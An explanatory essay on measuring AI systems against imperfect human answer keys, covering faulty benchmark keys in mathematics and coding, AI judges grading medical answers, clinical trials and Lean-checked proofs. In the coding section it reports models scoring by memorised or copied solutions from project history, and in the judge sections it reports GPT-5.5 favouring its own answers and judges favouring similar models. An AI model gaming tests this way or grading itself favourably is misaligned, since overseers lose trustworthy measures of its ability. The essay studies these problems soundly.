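The best models passed both thresholds on two-class SST and on SNLI. The confidence score was only 62% for two-class SST, which had 1,821 test cases, and 99.99% for SNLI, which had 10,000. However, the SNLI score was calculated with the lower ceiling, and the same formula gives about 70% with the stricter one. No model passed on five-class SST, but this doesn't show that people were better, because the annotators disagreed so often that the answer key was unreliable.

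These were early signs, but not proof, that models had overtaken average annotators on simple language tasks. The models had learned from labels collected in much the same way as the test labels, and the floor is least trustworthy in that case.

More recent models also repeat human errors. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions about European Union laws whose published text contained a mistake that officials later corrected. Most answers matched neither version. Of the 127 that matched one, 70 matched the corrected text and 57 the mistake. Where the correction changed what a rule covered, the mistake was more common, by 41 answers to 36. If a test-writer had copied the same mistakes into an answer key, the floor's assumption would have narrowly held over all the questions but failed on those about coverage. With only 59 questions,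 though, chance could easily have reversed either result.

Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small number of true answers to check the assumptions. In a hospital, these might come from later CT scans. But the floor depends on what happens when the majority is wrong, which is rare for a good panel. If the majority vote is right 96.5% of the time, 200 randomly chosen films will include only about seven where it is wrong, and only those can test the assumption. A hospital would need several thousand CT scans, or a way to find likely mistakes in the answer key.

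### Faulty keys in mathematics and coding

Even when experts write the questions carefully, an answer key can contain many more errors than they expect. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours to solve. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, originally estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. By October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025).

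A May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

The errors undermine some earlier conclusions about what models could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that models had solved 57% of the problems in the three easier tiers at least once. It guessed that repeated attempts would raise this to no more than 70%, allowed 10% for faulty problems, and concluded that about 20% were probably too hard for the models. More than 40% of the problems in these tiers later needed correction or removal, so a model's failure was weak evidence that a problem was too hard for it.

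Errors in the answer key seem to have affected rankings less than scores. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that scores rose while the order of the models stayed broadly similar. Independent errors in a key would have this effect, since they reduce every system's score without favouring any system. Comparisons between models and people are more vulnerable because people may share the key-writers' mistakes.

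Coding benchmarks use software tests as the answer key. In SWE-bench Verified, a model is given a description of a problem in a real program, and its fix counts as correct if the program then passes tests that came with the original human fix. Three engineers had vetted each of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark.

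Most of the faulty tests rejected correct fixes. One required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so an equally good fix that used another name would fail. Another task described one bug, but its tests checked fixes for three.

A model that solved every other task and none of those 82 would score about 84%. Leading models had already reached 80.9%, partly by relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth six percentage points, as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. Like the copying system in the opening example, the model gains its advantage on the tasks where the key is wrong.

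OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

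The best pass rate had already reached 80.3%, higher than the share of sound tasks on either count. At least eight percentage points of that score must have come from tasks that the agent review considered broken, or 14 points on the engineers' count. Some tests were too weak and accepted incomplete fixes. Copying may also have contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' change history.

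*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit posted on LessWrong, covered the whole set and classed 15% to 24% of tasks as unsolvable. This is somewhat lower than OpenAI's figure, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

### Finding mistakes in the key through disagreement

A strong system's disagreement with the key is a useful sign that the key may be wrong. If errors are independent, the yes-or-no key that is 90% correct is wrong in about 21% of its disagreements with a system that is 70% accurate, and in about 68% of its disagreements with one that is 95% accurate.

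In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) use this pattern to search for faulty questions. They estimated the ability of each of 114 models from the models' answers to about 21,000 questions. For each question, they then compared how well two curves fit the answers. In the first curve, a model's chance of matching the key rises towards 100% as ability increases, as it should on a sound question, while in the second it falls towards zero. They flagged the question if the falling curve fit better.

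The key was wrong or debatable for 81% of the flagged questions, compared with 3% of the rest. It was wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding debatable ones. Ranking questions by how many models overall disagreed with the key lowered this to 73.5%, so the abilities of the dissenting models matter. But Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 combine several strong models' opinions to decide which keys were wrong, so a mistake that strong models share could have made both the method and its evaluation wrong in the same way.

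Lists of faulty questions can also reveal copying. One model in the study, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the apparently wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on data related to the benchmarks, but its answers alone cannot confirm this. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) proposes a similar measure for speech recognition, the share of errors in the reference transcript that a model reproduces even though the recording contradicts them. Such measures directly test the assumption behind the floor.

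When a model's answer conflicts with the answer key, it is sometimes easy to check which is right. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*. The problem is to find every pair of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but GPT-5 gave a general rule that also covers others, such as 9 and 2. For that pair, mn − 1 is 17 and m² + n² is 85, which is 5 times 17. Anyone can check this, but an AI judge instructed to trust the key marked GPT-5 wrong. For the paper, mathematicians examined 100 cases where two AI judges disagreed about GPT-5's answers, and 14 of them involved a faulty problem or key.

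Agreement among models doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong, because models can share gaps in knowledge or misread a question in the same way. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three suspect questions from a difficult science benchmark by hand and found independent evidence that the label was wrong for only one.

Human reviewers therefore have to make the final decision, preferably before they see the model's answer. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, had models flag suspicious items in a test of which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. Three lexicographers reviewed the items independently, and a fixed two-out-of-three rule settled each case. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no acceptable answer. On hard items, the lexicographers agreed only moderately (0.54, where 0 is chance and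 1 is perfect agreement). Some of those items may have no single true answer, so a system's oracle accuracy on them would have no clear meaning. Using broader categories of meaning raised both the lexicographers' agreement and the models' accuracy.

Reviewing only the items where a model disagrees with the key creates a new bias. Suppose the 95% accurate system makes 50 errors on the 1,000 X-rays, and 20 of them are on films where the key has the same mistake. The system and the key disagree on 110 films. Specialists review all 110, correctly change the key on 80, and leave the other 30 as the system's errors. The system's score rises from 89% to 97%, two points above its true accuracy, because the 20 shared mistakes remain in the key. Another system that is also 95% accurate but makes independent errors would score only 93.2% against the corrected key, nearly four points lower.

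Several of the audits don't rule out this bias. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 items where models and annotators disagreed and attributed many of the apparent model errors to the annotators. It didn't check the items where they agreed, and speculated that shared mistakes were very rare. Land and Bikel excluded 1,685 questions on which every generative model gave the same answer, which in most cases matched the key. Their method cannot find a wrong answer in the key if every model gives that same answer.

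The audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, so it would mostly have missed tests that accepted bad fixes. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. OpenAI gave only the flagged tasks this closer review, so it is uncertain how many of the other 445 have weak tests.

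Reviewers can estimate the remaining errors by checking a random sample of items where the model and the key agree. Philippov and colleagues mention a 2020 study by Alt and colleagues that included a control sample alongside the items models had flagged. In the X-ray example, the system and the original key agree on 890 films, of which 20 are wrong. A random check of 200 of these films would find four or five of the mistakes on average, enough to show that the 97% score is too high. The specialists would have to review all 890 to be sure of finding every mistake.

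## Rubrics and AI judges in place of expert graders

Many medical questions, such as what to do about a sore wrist, have no single correct answer, so someone has to read and judge each answer a model gives. Specialists are slow and expensive, and developers want to grade thousands of answers every time they change a model. A common solution is for physicians to write a rubric, a weighted list of what a good answer should contain, in advance. An AI judge then checks each answer against the rubric.

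HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, works this way. *The Evolution of Health Care AI Benchmarking*, a briefing by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that 262 physicians helped define the criteria, write the rubrics and validate the grading. Most criteria are specific to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid.

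Suppose a patient writes that she fell on her hand yesterday, her wrist still hurts and her X-ray was normal. Early X-rays can miss a fracture of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone below the thumb. The table applies an invented rubric to one answer to her message.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that an early X-ray can miss a scaphoid fracture | 10 | Yes | 10 |
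| Recommends a new examination or scan within two weeks | 8 | No | 0 |
| Advises wearing a splint until then | 7 | Yes | 7 |
| Asks exactly where the wrist hurts | 5 | No | 0 |
| Claims that a normal X-ray rules out a fracture | −9 | No | 0 |
| Recommends strengthening exercises now | −6 | Yes | −6 |

The answer earns 11 points. The positive criteria add up to 30, so its score is 11/30, or 37%.

In HealthBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 receives the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and judges whether the answer meets it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the same procedure to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. This took 41,180 requests, about 30% of which concerned content to avoid.

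One wrong verdict can change a score considerably. If the answer about the wrist includes advice to see a doctor "if it keeps hurting", and the judge counts this as recommending a new examination within two weeks, the score rises from 37% to 63%. The score also leaves out anything the physicians didn't anticipate, such as a dangerous dose of painkiller or a treatment better than any they knew of. This problem grows as systems gain knowledge that the people who write the criteria lack.

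HealthBench Professional (2026) uses real chats between clinicians and AI models. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for clinicians, reports that at least three physicians adjudicated every example. The scoring adjusts for response length, presumably because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), which reports results on several medical benchmarks, only the final average has a floor of zero, so a single answer can score below zero and pull the average down. An answer to the wrist question that met only the two negative criteria would score −50%.

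### How closely AI judges match physicians

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's verdicts against physicians' on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed the 60,896 physician grades. Two physicians usually graded each item, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of items.

Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would reach 77% agreement. OpenAI therefore used macro F1, which scores the judge separately on "met" and "not met" verdicts and averages the two. The judge that always answers "met" scores about 0.44, and a perfect one scores 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on a sample and reported 0.707.

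GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. This is good evidence that it could stand in for an average physician grader, but much weaker evidence that its verdicts are correct, since a judge better than the physicians would also disagree with them often.

Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers but split on borderline ones. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Better-written test questions might therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because these faults explained about 3% of the variation.

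The choice of judge also affects the score. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five AI judges with HealthBench's physicians. GPT-5 marked criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians, while the largest open models were too lenient. A more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 had a macro F1 of 0.759 against physicians, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B reached 0.777 and a judge calibrated on physicians' decisions reached 0.826.

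### When physicians could no longer improve the answers

OpenAI also used HealthBench to test whether physicians could write better answers than its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians working without AI scored lowest. Physicians improved the answers of the September 2024 models by editing them, but their edits no longer improved the answers of the April 2025 models, o3 and GPT-4.1.

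To improve or grade an answer, a physician has to notice errors and omissions. If she can't find anything to improve in either of two answers, she will probably have trouble deciding which is better.

The physicians' edits may have improved the answers in ways the test missed, by removing padding that the rubric rewarded or correcting mistakes that no criterion covered. GPT-4.1 was also grading its own answers. And physicians had written the rubrics, so as a group they could specify what a good answer needed, even when an individual physician couldn't write one. That suggests using physicians' time to write criteria and settle specific factual disputes, and giving less weight to their overall impression of an answer.

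### AI judges against specialists

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared AI judges with specialists who used no rubric. They took 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, an AI reference tool for clinicians, during one week in June 2026. OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) answered them. For questions in their own specialties, 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, without knowing which system had written which. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

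The specialists ranked OpenEvidence first on all five measures. On accuracy, its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points. The margins were −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5.

The AI judges generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best, but they ordered the other systems differently. Feng and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when a judge's order matches the specialists' and −1 when it is the reverse. Gemini averaged 0.467, Claude 0.267 and GPT-5.5 −0.200. Gemini therefore put about 73% of pairs of systems in the same order as the specialists, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining several AI judges into a jury gave −0.067, worse than Gemini or Claude alone. The judges were also overconfident, reporting larger margins between systems than the specialists did.

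These correlations come from only four systems. Specialists rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so swapping those two would lower a judge's correlation as much as a serious mistake would. GPT-5.5's result as a judge is harder to explain this way, because it markedly favored its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, while specialists ranked them last on every measure.

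The specialists are an imperfect reference standard too. When two of them rated the same pair of answers, their ratings were within one step of each other on a five-point scale only about 75% of the time. Every system also had a positive margin on accuracy when its answer was longer, so length may have influenced the specialists' judgment. OpenEvidence ran the survey, and its own product came first. Only 1.2% of the physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. The researchers were not affiliated with the company and had agreed with it on the data collection plan.

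### Judges that share the system's mistakes

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges favour other models that make mistakes similar to their own, so barring models from judging themselves would remove only the most obvious form of self-preference. They asked nine AI judges to mark free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key, then compared the verdicts with the models' accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41%).

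Two accurate models will often agree because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues measured how much more models agree than their accuracy alone would predict. If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make independent errors, they will agree on 82%. If they instead agree on 94%, that is 12 points more out of a possible 18, for a similarity of 0.67. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

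Goel and colleagues found that every judge gave more favourable verdicts to models more similar to it, even after they controlled for accuracy. They also found that models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. Suppose a medical system recommends an outdated dose because it learned from old guidelines. A judge that learned from the same guidelines will accept the dose, and so will a jury of such judges. Greater agreement among judges therefore doesn't imply greater accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made AI judges agree more with one another but not more with people.

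Other biases are easier to detect and reduce. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges and found that an answer's style affected their preferences far more than the order of the answers did. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), judges usually became more accurate when asked to review their own verdicts for a named bias. This helps with a preference for neat formatting, but a review for that bias is unlikely to catch a wrong dose that the judge has accepted as correct.

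A dispute over a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study shows how hard it is to rule out such problems. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two AI tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. According to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), they first tested the systems on 500 questions from HealthBench and the exam-question set MedQA, with a panel of three AI models assessing the answers. On the open-ended HealthBench conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3%, Claude 77.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

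Peer reviewers objected that general-purpose models had trained on answers from these benchmarks, which would bias them towards similar models when they acted as judges. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes the review, which described the shared origins of the benchmark, the scoring and the models as "an unavoidable epistemic circularity". For instance, OpenAI created both HealthBench and the model that scored highest on these conversations.

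Oermann and colleagues responded by adding 100 questions based on real physician queries. Three physicians from a panel of 12 graded each answer without knowing its source, and the general-purpose models won again. Biased AI judges therefore can't account for the whole result. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and complained that HealthBench had marked down one of its answers for lacking a particular email header. UpToDate criticised the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical reference standard, but Oermann stood by the study.

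The specialists in Feng and colleagues' study preferred OpenEvidence even on HealthBench questions, by 14 percentage points on accuracy. The study's AI judges also generally ranked OpenEvidence first, at least on questions from its own users, so replacing people with AI judges is unlikely to be the only cause of the conflicting results. Feng's and Oermann's studies tested different model versions and took their real clinical questions from different products. Oermann's physicians also rated each answer separately, whereas Feng's specialists compared pairs of answers within their own specialties.

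### How many expert labels a judge can save

An inaccurate judge distorts rankings as a faulty answer key does, because systems lose points for correct answers that the judge rejects. Researchers can correct for this by having experts grade a random sample, even if the researchers don't know what is biasing the judge. Suppose an AI judge grades 100,000 answers and accepts 80% of them. Experts grade 500 of these and find 91% correct, while the judge accepted 82% of the same sample. The sample was probably a little easier than the full set, so the researchers lower the experts' 91% slightly. The more closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts', the larger this adjustment should be.

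Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that even with this kind of correction, a judge no more accurate than the system it grades can replace at most half of the expert labels, no matter how many verdicts it gives. The share of labels a judge can replace is at most ρ², where ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and the true ones, and for such a judge ρ² is never more than 0.5.

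The limit arises because a good system rarely makes mistakes. Suppose the system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. The judge is wrong as often as the system is, so measuring the judge's errors takes about as many expert labels as measuring the system's directly. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 bad answers and 100 good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. The best correction then uses half of the difference between the sample and the full set, which would lower the 91% above to 90%. In this case ρ² is 0.44, and 556 expert labels give the same precision as 1,000 without the judge. If the judge instead accepts 50 bad answers and rejects 50 good ones, using it saves only about 20% of the expert labels.

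The theorem covers right-or-wrong grading in which experts label a random sample and the method has no systematic error. It also assumes that the judge gives correct verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the system gives correct answers. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for the standard correction method when judges give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. In their main experiments, using a judge saved more than half the expert labels only when leading models graded Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. Savings were often well below the limit.

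The same result applies to human judges. If a physician reads 80% of X-rays correctly and the system reads 90% correctly, her readings can replace at most half of the CT scans that a hospital would need to measure the system's accuracy. She could replace more if checking the system's readings were easier than reading the X-rays herself. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could replace up to three-quarters of the scans.

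### Judges calibrated on expert reasoning

Breaking an expert's judgment into narrow questions can make checking easier. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges. Senior experts grade sample answers and explain their reasoning in interviews, and researchers turn the interviews into written standards. Other experts apply the standards independently, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. Developers then adjust an AI judge to reproduce the resulting labels as closely as possible.

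Goldfarb and colleagues tested the method on AI answers about the news. One judge sorted cited sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and scored 0.81 for agreement with the expert consensus, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.97 at identifying state-controlled outlets. Another judge scored 0.86 at deciding whether an answer was politically neutral.

The researchers also asked two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to write their own rubrics for source quality without expert labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the expert-guided judge scored 0.79 at identifying bad sources, compared with 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code. Expert guidance helped less with broader judgments. When the judge rated the sourcing of a whole response, its scores correlated only 0.37 with the experts', compared with 0.16 and 0.14 for the two agents.

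These results support using calibrated AI judges for specific checks with clear standards. They come from test sets of roughly 150 items, each labelled by two experts. Goldfarb and colleagues say that medicine would need its own experts and standards. A hospital might use such a judge to check whether thousands of answers cite current guidelines. It would have much less reason to trust the judge on a treatment plan that differs from what its specialists would recommend, because the judge learned from specialists' decisions and may have learned their mistakes too.

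## Tests that need no expert answer key

A hospital can rely less on its specialists' opinions if it checks an AI system's diagnosis against what later happens to the patient. If the system reports a cancer and the radiologist doesn't, a biopsy can show which of them was right. In other fields, a computer program can check the answer, or contradictions between a system's answers can expose a mistake. These tests still need some human judgment, but often on an easier question than the one the system answered.

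### Biopsies and later illness

A biopsy usually settles whether a lump is cancerous, although a pathologist has to read it. The larger problem is that doctors mostly biopsy patients they already suspect of having cancer. Suppose radiologists send 100 patients for biopsy and 50 have cancer. An AI system flags 45 of those 50, along with 20 patients whom the radiologists cleared. Researchers can either leave those 20 out of the test because they had no biopsy, or assume they are healthy and count them as false alarms. Either way, the system gets no credit for finding any cancers the radiologists missed.

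Following the cleared patients for a year or two fills part of this gap. Some mammography trials count interval cancers, which appear between a negative scan and the next scheduled one. An interval cancer isn't always a missed one, because a fast-growing tumour may not have been visible at the time of the scan. Finding more cancers isn't always better either, since some tumours would never have harmed the patient. Treatment can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm, as when a system predicts an imminent stroke and doctors prevent it.

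### The Kenyan primary-care trial

Randomised trials avoid this last problem by comparing groups of patients instead of scoring individual predictions. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial at 16 clinics that Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. The patients saw clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The tool ran on GPT-4o, read the officers' notes during the consultation and displayed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. Officers could ignore it.

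The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in. Two family physicians, who also didn't know the group, then reviewed each reported event. The trial still used expert judgment, but only to assess events that had already happened.

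Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other. The odds ratios in the table are adjusted for differences between officers and clinics. A ratio below 1 means the result was less common with the tool.

| Result | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
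| Appropriate diagnosis recorded | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan recorded | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. Patients were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other group. Neither comparison shows that the tool had any effect on treatment failure.

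The officers' diagnoses and plans improved on paper, but the trial did not show that their patients did better, perhaps partly because failures were rare. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer, with 33 in the whole trial, and detecting a modest change in them would take more than 100,000 patients.

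The better notes may also overstate the change in care, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. Officers often didn't follow its advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered their response unjustified in 716 cases.

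Two weeks may be too short to show the benefit of catching a condition that worsens over months. Michigan Public (2026) describes a child whom a clinician says she would have sent home if the tool had not alerted her. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

The trial is good evidence against a large short-term benefit from this tool in these clinics, which already had regular audits and peer review. It provides little evidence about a smaller benefit or a newer model. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study's design or analysis.

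*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a different design at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after reading an AI model's feedback. Physicians at the clinic then assessed the assisted and unassisted plans without knowing which was which, and the study also used laboratory tests. Comparing two plans for the same patient should require far fewer patients than counting rare failures. But where no laboratory test can show which plan is better, the comparison still depends on physicians' judgment.

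### Testing the system or the pair

The Kenyan trial cannot show how the AI would have performed alone, because it compared only officers with the tool and officers without it. A three-arm trial tests the AI alone, the clinician alone and the two together. Suppose clinicians are right in 70% of cases alone and 80% with the system. If the system alone is right in 75%, the pair is better than either, which researchers call complementarity. If the system alone is right in 90%, the clinicians have still improved by ten points, but the pair is ten points less accurate than the system alone. A trial without the AI-alone arm can't distinguish these situations.

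The third arm, in which the AI works alone, is easy to run on written cases because researchers can give the system the same cases, as both Goh trials did. It is much harder to run with real patients. Researchers can record what the system would have advised, but they can't observe the outcome of its plan unless someone carries it out. A full AI-alone arm would require treating patients without a clinician's review before anyone had shown that this was safe.

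Researchers also disagree about which arm should matter most. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI research focuses too much on whether a system can beat people by itself. They say such tests push developers towards replacing workers and reward confident answers over useful habits such as asking questions or admitting uncertainty. They also cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that the most accurate system isn't always the best teammate, because people may struggle to predict when it will be wrong.

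Testing human-AI pairs is slower and more expensive than testing AI alone, and the results depend on how skilled the participants are at working with AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and would keep standalone tests for basic screening, use simulated users for quick comparisons of designs, and use real participants for systems close to deployment. Their proposed first study would compare programmers alone, AI alone, and programmer-AI pairs at fixing real software problems. In some pairs, the person and the AI would work together in real time, and in others they would work at different times. The researchers would record how often people were right to accept or override the AI, and would test their unaided skill before and after.

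A hospital buying a tool for its physicians should test physicians using that tool. If it is deciding whether physicians should be able to overrule the system, it also needs to test the system alone. A good score for physicians and the system together could hide a dangerous system whose mistakes careful physicians happened to catch.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can check an answer without waiting for an outcome. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a mathematical statement and its proof. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, axioms and results already proved. It can therefore check the work of a system that is much better at mathematics than any available reviewer.

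On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean. If each family has one main result, roughly 156 main results have a formal version and roughly 216 do not.

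The results without a complete Lean proof are claims that still need review. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A complete Lean version of the argument would have failed at the wrong sign.

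Human review of the rest will be slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had formal verification. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Lean can check a proof that no human finds readable, if someone translates it into Lean first.

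Translating a proof into formal language may not take long. OpenAI said its model spent about 88 hours on a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and another 17 hours on formalisation and verification, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. But if a model writes the formal version, it may also write the statement that Lean checks, and Lean cannot check whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant.

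The twin prime conjecture shows how this can go wrong. It states that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and it went unproved for more than a century. A correct formal version is "for every number N, there is a larger number p such that p is prime and p + 2 is prime". Suppose the translator instead writes "such that if p is prime, then p + 2 is prime". This is trivially true, because it holds for any p that is not prime, such as an even number above 2. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader could wrongly conclude that a computer had verified the conjecture.

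Someone who understands the mathematics must therefore read the formal statement, the definitions it uses, and any assumptions the proof adds. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) discusses an earlier OpenAI release in which every result had a Lean proof, and likewise separates what the certificate guarantees from what it leaves to the reader. Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is new or important.

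A set of verified proofs also doesn't show how often the model succeeds. OpenAI published the manuscripts it considered significant enough to release, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports.

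Medicine has few questions precise enough for this kind of check. A program could confirm that a dose matches a formula based on the patient's weight, but not that the patient needs the drug.

### Contradictions between answers

Evaluators who can't tell whether an answer is correct can still check whether a model's answers contradict each other. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for contradictions in chess evaluations, forecasts and legal decisions. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that some sporting records would get worse over time, although a record can only stay the same or improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

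Suppose a medical system gives a patient a 30% chance of having cancer. Asked separately, it puts the chance at 60% if her next scan is positive and 40% if it is negative. The scan must come out one way or the other, so her overall chance is an average of the two figures, weighted by how likely each result is:

overall chance = 60% × P(positive) + 40% × P(negative)

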